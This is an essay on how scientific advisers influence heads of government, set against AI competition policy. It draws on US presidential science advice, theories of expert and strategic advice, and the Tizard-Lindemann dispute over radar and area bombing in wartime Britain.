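# How scientific advisers influence a state's AI development and competition policy

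## What scientific advisers do, and how their influence can be tested

A scientific adviser provides a government with technical knowledge when consulted but does not make the decision. Advisers may or may not hold office. Most of their work concerns small questions, such as which material to use in a piece of equipment or which grant to fund. But a few have advised presidents, prime ministers and party leaders on questions as large as whether to build the hydrogen bomb, and historians still argue about how much difference they made. AI has revived the argument because leaders again face a technology that few of them can judge for themselves and that rival states are also pursuing.

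Much of the evidence comes from the United States. In 1957, after the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik, President Dwight Eisenhower appointed James Killian as the first official presidential science adviser and set up the President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC), a White House panel of scientists that sat until 1973. Pielke and Klein (2009) note in *The Rise and Fall of the Science Advisor to the President* that Killian had trained in management and held no earned doctorate. Since 1976 the president's adviser has usually also run the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). Meanwhile, scientific advice spread across the government, from about 350 scientists advising federal bodies in 1950 to some 8,000 on about 400 committees by 2003. Pielke and Klein argue that over the same years the adviser's own job shrank to something closer to coordinating budgets.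 Holding the title is therefore weak evidence of influence.

### How advice reaches a leader

In *The Uses and Limitations of Science Advisors*, a chapter of their 1974 book *Advice and Dissent*, the physicists Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel explained why leaders need outside advisers even when they have many experts on staff. Information passes through many officials on its way up a bureaucracy, and each can delete something while few can add anything of worth. An outsider with a secure job elsewhere can speak more freely.

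Outside advice helps only if it reaches the head of government. An adviser has direct access if they can speak or write to the head of government without another official choosing what gets through. A gatekeeper is an official or adviser who makes that choice. Lewis Strauss, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission under Eisenhower, had no formal scientific training, yet he controlled most of what the president heard about nuclear testing.

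Scientific advisers influence leaders most directly through personal trust, as the physicist Frederick Lindemann did with Winston Churchill. Official rank alone does not give an adviser the same influence. Neal Lane, who advised President Bill Clinton, told Pielke and Klein that he sometimes went three weeks without seeing the president, while aides from the campaign saw Clinton often and played cards with him.

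A standing committee gives advisers regular contact with government but makes their advice somewhat less blunt. The current American committee, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), has about 30 members from science, engineering and industry. According to *Public advocates, private advisors* (2024), a history of the council, its first chairman sent draft reports to the Cabinet for comment before publishing them. Such a review probably softens the advice. Harvey Brooks, a Harvard dean who sat on many such bodies, thought their greatest hazard was "platitudinous consensus".

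Leaders also commission studies, which have a set question and an end date. The weakness of a study is that its panel disbands while the problem remains. Primack and von Hippel give the example of a 1960 NASA report that stressed the need to limit engine noise in a supersonic airliner. Officials had forgotten this advice by the time they chose the engines.

Scientists who haven't been asked for advice can still offer it by letter. The best-known example is the letter Albert Einstein signed on 2 August 1939, at the urging of the physicist Leo Szilard, to tell President Franklin Roosevelt that an atomic bomb might be possible.

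In AI, advice can also come from company heads whom the White House invites in. They may know more about next year's systems than any official does, but they also stand to gain or lose from the government's decisions. Adviser's bias is the gap between the decision an adviser wants and the one the leader would want if equally informed. It can come from money, but scientists with no financial stake can also be biased by loyalty to a laboratory or convictions about war and peace.

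Leaders create these routes and can close them. Jost, Kertzer and colleagues (2025) note in *The Role of Advisors* that leaders who depend on advisers also design the decision process to regulate the advisers' influence. Law can also affect advisers' access. Congress can call the director of OSTP to testify, which it cannot ordinarily do with a president's personal assistants. Allan Bromley, who held the post under George H. W. Bush, suspected that the White House kept him outside the inner circle for that reason.

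### Advice on facts and advice on policy

Some of the questions leaders ask are factual, at least in form, such as whether a device will work, whether a rival can build it and how soon, and whether two states that agree to limits can detect each other's cheating. Checking that a rival keeps an agreement, by technical or other means, is called verification. Whether to build the device is a policy question, on which a physicist has no more authority than anyone else.

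A leader can accept an adviser's technical judgment and still choose a different policy. President Jimmy Carter's political staff wanted him to promise that the country would draw 20% of its energy from renewable sources by 2000. His science adviser, Frank Press, thought the goal unachievable, but Carter made the promise anyway. Press recalled that on this and several other occasions, Carter told him he agreed with the technical evaluation but would take another course for political reasons. Press considered this reasonable for a president.

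Experts who agree on the facts can also disagree about policy. Around 1960 the physicists Hans Bethe and Edward Teller argued in public about a treaty to ban nuclear tests. Herman Wolk, a historian at Strategic Air Command, described the dispute in *Scientists, Politics, and the Bomb* (1962). By his account, all scientific opinion accepted that a state could muffle a small underground explosion by setting it off in a very large cavity. The two men differed in their judgement of Soviet intentions, which physics could not settle. Bethe, who had talked with Soviet scientists at Geneva, thought the Soviet Union did not intend to cheat and that the political gain outweighed the risk. Teller would not rest American security on Soviet truthfulness.

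Primack and von Hippel thought that advisers could not, in practice, confine themselves to facts. High-level decisions almost never rest on adequate information, and waiting for more is itself a decision. Someone has to judge how much weight to give a technical uncertainty, and the person best placed to do so is usually the one who understands it. *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision Making* (Jost, Kertzer and colleagues, 2024) separates the information advisers supply from the policies they recommend, and places between them a third kind of advice, problem representation, which means telling the leader what sort of situation this is. For example, persuading a president that a rival's laboratory is the start of a race comes close to recommending that the state join it.

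### What advice can change

Pace is how fast a programme runs. Truman's scientific advisers opposed a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb, and part of the dispute was about pace. A crash programme takes priority over cost and other projects so that it can finish early. Direction is what a programme builds, or whether it seeks advantage or limits. A government that moves money from offensive missiles to interceptors has changed direction, even if it spends the same sum. Competition policy here means how a state treats a rival in a technology, not antitrust law. The state can race, deny the rival what it needs, match it, restrain itself or agree limits. Eisenhower was choosing a competition policy when he sought a test-ban treaty with the Soviet Union.

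Roosevelt ordered the atomic bomb through a state-owned programme, but private companies build most frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, and a president does not order those in the same way. Governments can still influence AI development through policy. They can forbid or license the sale of advanced chips abroad (export controls), which affects a rival's pace. They can require tests before a company releases a model, which may slow their own side. Military purchases and state research funding also influence what developers work on, and only governments can negotiate limits with other governments. An AI adviser who changes none of these policies has had little effect on state policy, even if the press mentions the adviser often.

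### Five questions for every case

Cases as far apart as British radar and American chip controls are hard to compare unless each one faces the same questions.

1. What did the leader intend before the advice? Letters, budgets and minutes from before the meeting are better evidence than anyone's recollection after it.
2. Did the adviser have direct access? If not, the gatekeeper's views matter as much as the adviser's.
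3. Was the content new to the leader? A fact the leader already knew cannot explain a change of mind, though a new framing of it might.
4. Who opposed the advice, and with what power? Persuading a president against a united military is a different feat from persuading one whom nobody is contradicting.
5. Did the decision change, and did the change last? Some advisers win the meeting and lose the budget two years later.

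A pesticide inquiry that Primack and von Hippel present as the American system at its best shows how the questions apply outside weaponry. In June 1962 *The New Yorker* began to print Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring*, on the harm that DDT and other pesticides do. Richard Garwin, a physicist on PSAC, handed out copies at the next monthly meeting and pressed for an inquiry. President John F. Kennedy had no fixed policy on pesticides but had voiced concern, and his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, appointed a panel. The panel had good access, since Wiesner reported to Kennedy. Carson had already published the central warning, and the panel added an official judgement that she was largely right. The Department of Agriculture opposed the panel and was powerful enough to spray Norfolk, Virginia, during the inquiry despite the panel's vigorous objections. Kennedy released the report in May 1963 and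 said that he had already asked the agencies to carry it out. Federal policy began to turn away from mass spraying, but curbing commercial misuse took years of further effort, including lawsuits by outside groups.

The scientists mattered because they turned public alarm into a government position. That is a weaker claim than saying PSAC changed American pesticide policy.

### Telling influence from agreement

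When a leader follows an adviser's recommendation, the adviser may have changed the leader's mind, or the leader may have already wanted that course and picked an adviser who would recommend it.

The standard puzzle about advisers' influence is Eisenhower and the nuclear test ban. Greene (2006), in *Eisenhower, Science Advice, and the Nuclear Test-Ban Debate, 1945-1963*, holds that Eisenhower personally wanted a ban. Snead (2008), in a review of the book, dates that commitment to 1954 at the latest and reports that Strauss kept almost every dissenting opinion from the president before 1957. Eisenhower began to hear from scientists who supported a ban only once he had PSAC. Yet another reviewer took Greene's thesis to be that the scientists played the "pivotal role" in shaping his attitudes. Both descriptions can be right, because Eisenhower already had the aim and PSAC gave him a technical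 case strong enough to set against the experts who had told him that a ban was dangerous. The advice influenced whether and when he acted, though he still left office without a treaty.

Political scientists have the same difficulty measuring the influence of lobbyists. *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (Dür, 2008) describes three methods and finds fault with each. Researchers can compare the outcome with what a group wanted (preference attainment), ask people who they think mattered (attributed influence), or follow a decision step by step through the evidence (process-tracing). On the test ban, preference attainment would count as a success for PSAC any move Eisenhower made toward its position, although he had leaned that way for years. Attributed influence relies on witnesses, who may misremember or exaggerate their own part. Process-tracing comes closest to answering the five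 questions, but it needs papers that governments are slow to release.

Leaders tend to pick scientists who are likely to agree with them. Primack and von Hippel say this was routine for presidential science advisers, and they cite Anne Cahn's study of the advisers on missile defence. Almost none of the advisers who served only the president supported deployment, and almost none who served only the Pentagon opposed it. A panel's conclusion could therefore have been guessed from whether it advised the president or the Pentagon.

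But the leader's choice of advisers does not explain everything. Jost and colleagues (2024) assembled records of 2,685 meetings between American presidents and their foreign-policy advisers from 1947 to 1988. They estimated how hawkish each of 1,134 participants was from biographical details, using surveys of comparable officials as a guide, and then counted the conflictual decisions against adversaries that each meeting produced. Hawkishness varied at least five times as much within administrations as between them, which suggests that hawkish presidents did not simply hire hawkish advisers. Other things equal, the expected number of conflictual decisions per meeting rose from 0.14 when the advisers who spoke were the least hawkish in the data to 0.42 when they were the most hawkish. The president's own hawkishness showed no systematic effect, but this result is weak because the data cover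 only eight presidents.

This is good evidence that advisers do more than repeat what the president already thinks, but it is not specific to scientists. The advisers were also not randomly assigned to meetings. The study controlled for the agenda and for differences between administrations, but a president who is already leaning toward using force may still invite the people who will argue for it.

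Governments sometimes consult advisers more for their names than for their advice. *Public advocates, private advisors* calls this symbolic use and distinguishes it from instrumental use, in which experts help work out what to do. Myron Tribus, a former assistant secretary of commerce, said that with the National Academy of Sciences behind him, he could face a congressional hearing without fear of being told he had not consulted the right people. A committee used this way may have all its recommendations adopted without having changed anything.

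### Why accounts overstate influence

Advisers write much of the history of advising. In 1963 Wiesner, who then held Killian's old post, wrote that Killian and PSAC had made possible many presidential decisions "which would have been impossible otherwise". That same year he asked the Senate to keep funding the office that paid for PSAC, and used the pesticide report as his example. He may well have been right about the report, but he had an incentive to choose a success. Brooks records the general view that the years from Killian's appointment to Kennedy's death were the high point of scientific advice. Pielke and Klein think much of that golden age is myth, and note that it came only a few years after Strauss had the FBI investigate scientists who disagreed with him.

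Physics Today's *What it takes to be a presidential science adviser* (2016) found many former advisers candid about failure when recalling their work. Donald Hornig, who served on PSAC under Kennedy, recalled that the committee advised against a Moon landing because of the cost, and Kennedy rejected the advice. Such an admission is more credible than a claim of success because the adviser gains nothing by making it.

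The larger distortion comes from cases that are never written about. Historians rarely cover a memorandum that a president ignored, unless the decision was so important that they went looking for the dissenters, as they did with the hydrogen bomb. Secrecy biases the sample further. Most PSAC reports dealt with military matters and were still secret when Primack and von Hippel wrote, so their main example was a civilian study that anyone could read. PCAST's drafts and internal correspondence are also closed to the public as "predecisional". *Public advocates, private advisors* treats private deliberation and low publicity as signs that a committee is doing real advisory work, which means that outsiders see the least of the advice most likely to influence decisions.

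Closed files can hide advisers' influence as well as their failures, which most benefits gatekeepers, the advisers who control which arguments reach a leader. Strauss influenced Eisenhower largely by keeping arguments from him, so a historian who had only the minutes of their meetings would have trouble detecting this influence.

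## Theories of when leaders follow expert advice

Political scientists and economists have several explanations for why a head of government would let an expert change a decision. Peter Haas and his colleagues argue that leaders turn to experts when they do not understand a problem, and that the experts then define it for them. Game theorists assume that advisers have their own aims, so a sensible leader discounts their advice. Scholars of bureaucracy focus on the ministries, which hold the information and carry out the orders. Sceptics think that leaders have usually already made up their minds and want experts to justify the choice. These explanations overlap, but each has implications that documents from a particular case could contradict.

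### Epistemic communities

An epistemic community is a network of recognised experts who share standards of proof, a policy aim and beliefs about causes. In his introduction to a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, Haas (1992) explained how such a network can influence a state.

Haas's definition of an epistemic community excludes most groups of experts. Economists as a whole are a profession without a common policy, although a school such as the Keynesians may qualify. Lobbies have a policy but no agreed body of knowledge behind it. In the international disputes over whaling, whale biologists formed an epistemic community, while the industry's managers were an interest group and environmentalists a lobbying coalition. Haas expected members of an epistemic community to withdraw from the debate if evidence undermined their beliefs about causes, and an interest group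 to carry on.

The process starts with uncertainty, which leaders often fail to notice until a crisis exposes how little they understand. They then cannot tell which policy would serve even their own political interests, and their agencies' standard procedures no longer fit. Experts can explain what causes what, who stands to win or lose, and which options will not work. The leader still makes the final choice, but from a list that the experts have shortened. Some experts take government posts, where their views can outlast the crisis.

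Haas's theory concerns cases where leaders are uncertain how a physical or social process works, such as the chemistry of the ozone layer, and need experts to describe it. He distinguished this from guesses about what other states intend. Bethe and Teller's disagreement over whether the Soviet Union would cheat on a test ban therefore falls largely outside his theory, even though both men were physicists.

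The special issue contains some persuasive cases. William Drake and Kalypso Nicolaïdis studied the experts who convinced governments to bring services, such as banking, into world trade talks. Governments had not previously spoken of services as trade, so they are unlikely to have already held the experts' view. John Ikenberry found that British and American economists shaped the post-war monetary settlement, but that experts could agree only on matters that were not politically contested. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, credited American arms-control experts with a key role in the ideas behind limits on missile defence. But Haas himself acknowledged that earlier research had found scientists' effects on American policy to be slight and short-lived.

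Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, drew together what other scholars had found about when these networks succeed. Her summary comes to five conditions:

- The issue is uncertain and politically salient, or leaders are unhappy with existing policy.
- The experts have access to all the top decision-makers they need and can anticipate what other players will do.
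- The field suits technical treatment. It has respected numbers, it concerns natural more than social systems, and the experts' goals fit the norms of existing institutions.
- The experts act at an early phase, when they can set the terms of debate, or at a technocratic phase, when officials are working out details.
- The experts are more cohesive and surer of their aims than their rivals, and they share high professional standing.

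Cross condensed this list from an earlier survey by Anthony Zito, and many of the underlying studies concern European or environmental policy. The list doesn't weight the conditions, which matters because a weapons decision usually meets some and not others. Physicists can calculate a bomb's yield, and leaders are often uncertain whether it will work. But whether to race a rival state is among the least technocratic decisions, and the armed forces can be at least as cohesive as the scientists. In *Activism by the AI Community*, Belfield (2020) applied the same five conditions to AI researchers and judged most of the conditions favourable.

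Cross differs from Haas on uncertainty, which she regards as the normal state of international affairs. She argues that a crisis may lead governments to call in experts without making those governments more likely to follow the advice. She puts more weight on cohesion, which she thinks experts build through demanding selection and training, frequent meetings, shared professional norms and a common culture. In *The Limits of Epistemic Communities*, Cross (2015) concluded that two European Union security bodies were not epistemic communities, even though high-level experts staffed both.

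How much cohesion a community needs is unclear, since Adler described the arms-control experts as several factions united against common rivals. A historian who knows that a group won may also be inclined to see it as cohesive. Haas's recommended method, which offers some protection against this bias, is to identify members and their beliefs from early publications and testimony, then compare countries where the group was active with countries where it was not. If a state without such experts changed policy at the same time and in the same way, the experts probably did not cause the change.

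The political scientist Ronald Krebs doubts that the theory applies to the largest decisions. He accepts that experts may dominate technical questions, such as the effects of pollution, but thinks leaders seldom learn from them about the basic issues of international politics. Cross replies that many epistemic communities work inside government, where they have easier access. This reply answers the objection about access better than it answers Krebs's doubt about experts' influence on basic political issues.

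### Strategic advice

In Haas's account, experts persuade leaders because leaders accept their authority. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, asked how much an adviser can convey when the leader knows the adviser has different goals. In their model, only the adviser knows the truth, the leader cannot check the adviser's messages, and sending a message does not directly affect either party's payoff.

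In the standard example, the truth is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. It might represent how much funding a weapons programme should get, from nothing (0) to the most the state could spend (1). The leader wants the decision to match the truth. The adviser wants the decision to exceed the truth by an amount b, the adviser's bias. Each loses the square of the distance between the actual decision and the one they wanted.

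Suppose b is 0.1. If the leader took every report at face value, an adviser who knew the true value was 0.3 would report 0.4. A leader who foresaw this would subtract 0.1, the adviser would respond by exaggerating more, and exact figures would lose their meaning.

A rougher report can survive. Let the adviser report only "low" or "high", with the dividing line at a point a. On hearing "low", the leader chooses the middle of the lower range, a/2. On hearing "high", the leader chooses the middle of the upper range, (1 + a)/2. The adviser will respect the line only if, when the truth is exactly a, the two decisions are equally attractive. At that point the adviser wants a + b, which must lie halfway between them:

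a + b = ½ × [a/2 + (1 + a)/2], which gives a = 1/2 − 2b.

With b at 0.1, the line between "low" and "high" falls at 0.3, and the leader chooses 0.15 after a "low" report and 0.65 after a "high" one. An adviser who knows that the truth is 0.3 wants 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both choices, so lying gains the adviser nothing. The line is below the midpoint because the leader has to allow for an adviser who always wants more. The adviser usually reports "high", which is less informative than the rarer "low" because it leaves a wider range of possibilities.

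More precise advice requires a smaller bias. In this example, n different messages are credible only if 2n(n − 1)b is less than 1, so three messages require a bias below 1/12. When b reaches 1/4, the dividing line reaches 0 and the adviser can convey nothing, despite knowing the exact answer. Crawford and Sobel proved under much more general assumptions that the adviser reveals only the interval that contains the truth. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found mistakes in part of the proof but confirmed that the theorem was correct.

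Even rough advice helps the leader. With no advice, the leader would choose 0.5 and lose 0.083 on average, and the two messages reduce that loss to 0.031. But a leader who let the adviser decide would lose only 0.01, the square of the adviser's bias. A leader who knows that an adviser's bias is small may therefore do better to delegate the decision than to listen and then decide. Real leaders have to guess the size of the bias, and the loss from guessing wrong could be large.

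Crawford and Sobel's model also has equilibria in which the leader ignores everything the adviser reports. They showed that the leader does better the closer the two people's preferences are, if they settle on the most informative equilibrium. A historian can test this if letters or votes reveal both people's preferences before the advice was given. The model would be wrong about a leader who repeatedly adopted detailed recommendations that the leader could not check from someone known to want a very different policy.

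Bias can nevertheless make some advice more persuasive. In *The value of biased information*, Calvert (1985) showed that a rational leader can sometimes do best to consult people who share the leader's leanings. In *When biased advice is a good thing*, Myers (1998) applied Calvert's model to foreign policy and argued that an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser can warn a leader of danger in a way that a neutral adviser cannot.

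Suppose a leader thinks a proposed weapon has an even chance of working. A neutral adviser judges such weapons correctly four times in five. An enthusiast endorses 95% of the weapons that would work and 60% of those that would not. If the neutral adviser rejects the weapon, the leader should lower that estimate to 20%. If the enthusiast rejects it, the estimate should fall to about 11%, because enthusiasts reject so few weapons that would work. The enthusiast's endorsement should raise the estimate only to about 61%.

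Now suppose the leader would cancel the weapon only if its chance of working fell below 15%. The neutral adviser's opinion could never change that decision, so the enthusiast is the only one worth consulting. This makes it harder to interpret the evidence that presidents pick scientists who agree with them. Some presidents probably want reassurance, but others may pick such people because nobody else's objection would change their minds.

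Myers claims that leaders give a supporter's objection more weight than an opponent's. This depends on the leader believing that the adviser's leaning hasn't changed. A hawk who opposes a weapon may instead look like a former hawk and lose influence. The claim would fail if leaders regularly gave a supporter's objection no more weight than an opponent's.

### Bureaucratic control

According to the bureaucratic account, ministries influence decisions because they collect most of the information leaders see, draft the options and carry out whatever is decided. An outside scientist may persuade the leader and then depend on the ministry that lost the argument to write the budget.

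Ministries acquired much of this power by hiring experts. Haas reports that the world's 70 independent countries had about 850 ministries around 1950, and 140 countries had about 2,500 by 1975. The American government's scientific and technical staff grew from 123,927 in 1954 to 238,041 in 1983. Demortain (2017) argues that international bureaucracies also shape the data on which their programmes rest, so outside experts do not own the relevant knowledge. The imbalance between government and outside experts is greatest in weapons work. Gottstein and Matz (2007), in *Political problems facing governments in using scientific advice*, note that virtually all experts on nuclear weapons and space technology may be government employees. They add that outside scientists often take good advice to the wrong officials because they do not know who really prepares a decision.

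Organisations also tend to repeat what they have done before. When Norway began to regulate offshore oil rigs in the 1970s, the responsible ministry applied the safety rules it had used for tankers. The political scientist James Q. Wilson thought that large organisations generate more new ideas than small ones but are less likely to adopt them. If so, a defence ministry may reject the best proposal even if it came from one of its own employees.

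Yet officials do not always act in line with their ministry's interests. Haas cites research showing that specialised training and personal views affect how far professionals sympathise with their agency's mission. Leaders can also redesign their advisory process, as Jost and colleagues noted.

The theory would be hard to defend if leaders often adopted an outsider's proposal over the responsible ministry's objections and had it carried out in full. The pesticide inquiry under Kennedy had a mixed result, since the scientists persuaded the president but not the Department of Agriculture. Leaders sometimes get around a hostile ministry by founding a new agency. This shows that the old ministry's power is limited, but it is consistent with the theory because the outsiders now have their own bureaucracy.

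### Advice as justification

Sceptics argue that leaders first choose a policy for political reasons and then find experts who support it. Gottstein and Matz claim that most politicians listen to scientific advice only if it agrees with their plans. Politicians may reject good advice because it would lose them votes, or because the opposition has already endorsed it. Their claim is testimony from people concerned with getting independent advice to governments, without a count of cases, but Carter's promise on renewable energy fits it well.

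Haas accepts that leaders sometimes consult experts to legitimate a policy, to get data that excuse waiting, or to share the blame if the policy fails. But he argues that these experts sometimes impose their own views and move policy toward goals the leader never intended. Once a leader gives a panel public standing, the panel can use it to embarrass the government.

Leaders who have not decided in advance may sincerely follow the evidence and still reach the conclusion they were already inclined towards, because the evidence they receive can be biased in the same direction. *The Politics of Biased Information* (2009) presents a model in which the information supplied to a policymaker takes on the policymaker's bias if that bias is strong enough.

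States also reach different decisions from the same expert evidence. Haas cites comparisons of how the United States and Britain assessed the insecticides aldrin and dieldrin, and of how Canada and the United States regulated the herbicide alachlor. He refers readers to Sheila Jasanoff's *Risk Management and Political Culture* (1986) for other influences on whether regulators accept a scientific consensus. Such differences between states count against the view that scientific agreement is enough to settle policy. They do not prove that the advice had no effect, since the same evidence could have influenced two governments by different amounts.

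The sceptical view that leaders use experts to justify decisions they have already made is harder to defend if a leader's earlier papers point one way, an adviser argues for another, and the leader then changes course despite the political damage. It is more plausible if the leader commissioned the panel after the decision or dropped members who dissented. Leaders can only go so far in using experts this way, because experts lend legitimacy only while other people believe they might have disagreed.

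### Direct access, rival advisers and secrecy

All sides expect influential advisers to have access to leaders, but they disagree about why. Haas argues that access to the top decision-makers helps experts persuade them. Game theorists would expect access to achieve little if the adviser and leader want very different things. In their standard example, an adviser with a bias of 1/4 or more could see the leader every day and convey nothing. Those who favour the bureaucratic account think meetings with the leader matter less than control of an office that writes options or spends money. Sceptics think leaders give access to people who already agree with them, so advisers with access would appear influential even if their advice changed no decisions. Advisers inherited from a predecessor help test this explanation, because the leader did not choose them for their views.

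The accounts also differ over whether a leader should hear one adviser or several. Haas and Cross argue that a group of experts is most persuasive when its members give the same advice, and that a rival group makes it harder for them to persuade. Their claim is about the experts' influence, not the quality of the leader's decision.

In the strategic model, disagreement between advisers can help the leader. Suppose the leader in the standard example also consults someone who wants the decision 0.1 lower than the leader does, and both advisers report at the same time. They can credibly reveal whether the truth lies below 0.2, between 0.2 and 0.8, or above 0.8, which reduces the leader's average loss from 0.031 to 0.019. The gain comes from the advisers' opposite biases, so a second adviser with the same bias as the first would not produce the same gain.

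Students of bureaucracy would ask who chooses the advisers and who summarises their disagreement, since an official who does both can make a divided panel look united. Sceptics would expect a leader with several advisers to have more freedom, because the leader can pick whichever expert supports the preferred policy. They would therefore expect leaders to keep their original plans when advisers disagree, whereas the game theorists would expect leaders who hear opposed advisers to change their plans more often when the facts are against those plans.

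Secrecy weakens the checks that experts place on one another. According to Cross, Haas thinks experts need tests of truth and peer-reviewed publications to validate what they know. A secret programme leaves fewer people able to validate expert knowledge, though they may be more cohesive and closer to the leader. Ministries gain from this restriction because they decide who has clearance.

Secrecy also affects whether an adviser can mislead a leader. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts Crawford and Sobel's approach with models in which people can withhold evidence but cannot fake it. If a leader knows test results exist and an adviser refuses to show them, the leader can assume they are bad. But a leader who does not know about the tests has no reason to be suspicious, and one who lacks independent experts with clearance may be unable to interpret the results and so have to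 trust the adviser's account of them.

Secret advice is harder for sceptics to explain, because a leader cannot publicly justify a policy with a report that the public is not allowed to read. Secret reports can still help a leader win over a cabinet or share blame with officials later. The best evidence against the sceptics would therefore be a case in which a leader sought advice, showed it to nobody and dropped an earlier plan to follow it.

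## Tizard, Lindemann and the danger of a single adviser in Britain, 1934 to 1942

Henry Tizard and Frederick Lindemann both advised the British government on air warfare before and during the Second World War. Tizard, a chemist, worked mainly through a committee, while Lindemann, a physicist, was a close friend of Winston Churchill. The novelist and civil servant C. P. Snow, who knew both men, made their quarrel famous in his 1960 Harvard lectures and in *Science and Government* (1961). Snow told the story as a warning about lone advisers, but later writers have disputed whether the facts support it.

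### Tizard's committee and radar

In 1934 Britain had almost no defence against bombers. Late that year the Air Ministry set up the Committee for the Scientific Survey of Air Defence under Tizard, and it began work in January 1935. It had the narrow task of finding out whether recent science could help defend the country against hostile aircraft. According to Snow (1960), hardly anyone in government took an interest in the committee. But Tizard insisted on choosing his own colleagues, the physiologist A. V. Hill and the physicist Patrick Blackett. Hill had been a soldier in the First World War and Blackett a naval officer, so both could talk to military men on equal terms.

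Radar originated outside the committee. Arnold Wilkins of the Radio Research Station suggested to his superior, Robert Watson-Watt, that a receiver might pick up radio waves reflected from an aircraft. In early 1935 Wilkins tried this near Daventry and detected an aircraft up to eight miles away. A full radar set sends out pulses and calculates the distance from the time each echo takes to return. An echo from 100 miles away takes about a thousandth of a second.

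A bomber flying at 200 miles an hour covers eight miles in less than three minutes, so the trial had shown only that the idea was worth pursuing. The committee gave radar priority over other proposals and, Snow said, began to teach officers how to use it long before anyone had proved it would work. The Royal Air Force (RAF) brought its coastal radar chain, Chain Home, into service in 1938 and had it working when war began in 1939. The stations could detect aircraft about 100 miles away, which gave roughly half an hour's warning.

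The RAF also had to get the warning to its pilots quickly, because tests showed that sightings could be out of date by the time they reached the fighters. It built a telephone network that combined reports from radar stations and human observers into a single picture, which ground controllers used to direct the fighters. Scientists could not have designed this system without officers who understood both the radar and the flying. Churchill later credited the committee's work for the success in the Battle of Britain.

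Tizard managed this without a prime minister's favour. He had been the senior civil servant in the Department of Scientific and Industrial Research, and other senior officials trusted him. His committee also belonged to the ministry that would use the result, so he did not have to overcome a hostile one.

Lindemann joined Tizard's committee in July 1935. Churchill, then out of office, had been attacking the government over air defence, and ministers offered him a seat on a defence subcommittee to quieten him. Churchill accepted on condition that Lindemann join Tizard's committee. Lindemann objected at once to the priority given to radar and preferred several other devices, including bombs for use against aircraft in the air (*Salesmen in Power*, The Spectator, 1961).

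In Snow's account, reported in the Harvard Crimson's *Snow Continues Parable of Government Policy* (1960), two members then resigned to save the committee, and the government re-formed it without Lindemann. Snow believed that work on radar would have stopped if Lindemann had taken over. Nobody can test this. Snow had heard about the quarrel from the surviving participants, and Lindemann had died in 1957.

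### Lindemann's office and the Butt Report

When Churchill became prime minister in 1940, Lindemann came into government with him and Tizard lost his position. Lindemann, who became Lord Cherwell in 1941, ran the prime minister's Statistical Section, a small office described in The Past's *Churchill and the scientists*. His staff checked the armed services' claims, including those about bombing accuracy, according to the catalogue of his papers (Alton and Latham-Jackson, 1981).

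In 1941 Lindemann had David Bensusan-Butt, a civil servant, compare 633 photographs taken from bombers with what the crews had reported. The Butt Report, which circulated that August, found that only one in three of the aircraft recorded as attacking their target had come within five miles of it. The figure was two in three over the French ports, one in four over Germany and one in ten over the industrial Ruhr. Two in five got within five miles under a full moon, but only one in fifteen under a new moon. This was a generous standard, since a circle with a five-mile radius covers almost 80 square miles. Post-war studies found that 49% of the bombs dropped between May 1940 and May 1941 had fallen in open country.

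The RAF could respond by improving its navigation or by choosing targets too big to miss. Its commanders disputed Butt's statistics and ordered a study of their own. In September 1941 their planners calculated from the damage to British cities that 4,000 bombers could destroy 43 German towns. Charles Portal, the head of the RAF, argued that such a force could win the war in six months. Churchill doubted this, and critics in the other services wanted the resources for themselves.

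### The housing paper

On 30 March 1942 Lindemann sent Churchill a short paper offering "a simple method" of estimating what bombing could achieve. The reasoning went as follows:

1. Raids on Birmingham, Hull and elsewhere had shown that a ton of bombs on a built-up area demolished 20 to 40 dwellings and made 100 to 200 people homeless.
2. A new bomber would fly nearly 14 missions in its life and carry about 3 tons each time, which comes to about 40 tons.
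3. Each bomber could therefore make 4,000 to 8,000 people homeless.
4. Britain expected to build about 10,000 heavy bombers by the middle of 1943. If half of their total load fell on built-up areas, that would be 200,000 tons.
5. Germany had 58 towns of more than 100,000 people, and they held over 22 million people, about a third of the population. At the rate in step 1, 200,000 tons would make 20 to 40 million people homeless, so most of the people in these towns would lose their homes.

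Lindemann also argued that destroying houses would damage morale, because people seemed to mind losing their home more than having friends or even relatives killed. Hull had shown signs of strain after losing a tenth of its houses, and he thought ten times as much damage to each German town would "break the spirit of the people".

The upper figure of 40 million exceeds the towns' population because the method ignores bombs that fall on ruins. A simple correction is to assume that the bombs fall at random. If h is Lindemann's estimate of the number made homeless divided by the number of inhabitants, the share who lose their homes is 1 − e^(−h), which is about 60% for the lower figure and 84% for the upper. Most people would still be homeless, so the serious weaknesses were in the numbers he started from.

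Tizard questioned those numbers in a letter to Lindemann on 15 April. He expected 7,000 bombers, not 10,000, and doubted that more than a quarter of the bombs would land on target. He also thought the new navigation aids would not be ready before 1943. His first two corrections reduce the 200,000 tons to 70,000. Snow reported that Tizard found the estimate five times too high, so Tizard must have made further corrections. Blackett independently found it six times too high, according to a passage from Snow quoted in Wilkie's *Massacre by miscalculation*.

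The assumption about accuracy is particularly hard to defend. Lindemann expected half of the bombs to hit built-up areas, although his own office had found that only a quarter of the attacking aircraft came within five miles of targets in Germany. Whole towns were easier to hit than factories, and he was counting on better equipment, but no results yet justified his figure. He replied to Tizard that he had done the calculation for the prime minister's benefit, not for statistical analysis, and that the effect on Germany would be catastrophic even if the bombing fell short of his figures.

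Lindemann's claim about morale was weaker still. J. D. Bernal and Solly Zuckerman, the scientists studying Hull and Birmingham, issued their survey on 8 April, after Lindemann had sent his paper. They found anxiety but no mass anti-social behaviour, and no measurable effect on the health of either town.

After the war, Snow told his Harvard audience that the bombing survey had shown the estimate to be ten times too high. In a letter to the Earl of Birkenhead, Lindemann's biographer, Zuckerman (1961) traced this figure to an address by Blackett and noted that the American survey's report on housing had nothing about such an error. Snow later cited the British official history to support his claim, according to the historian Lisa Jardine's lecture *Science and Government: C. P. Snow and the Corridors of Power*.

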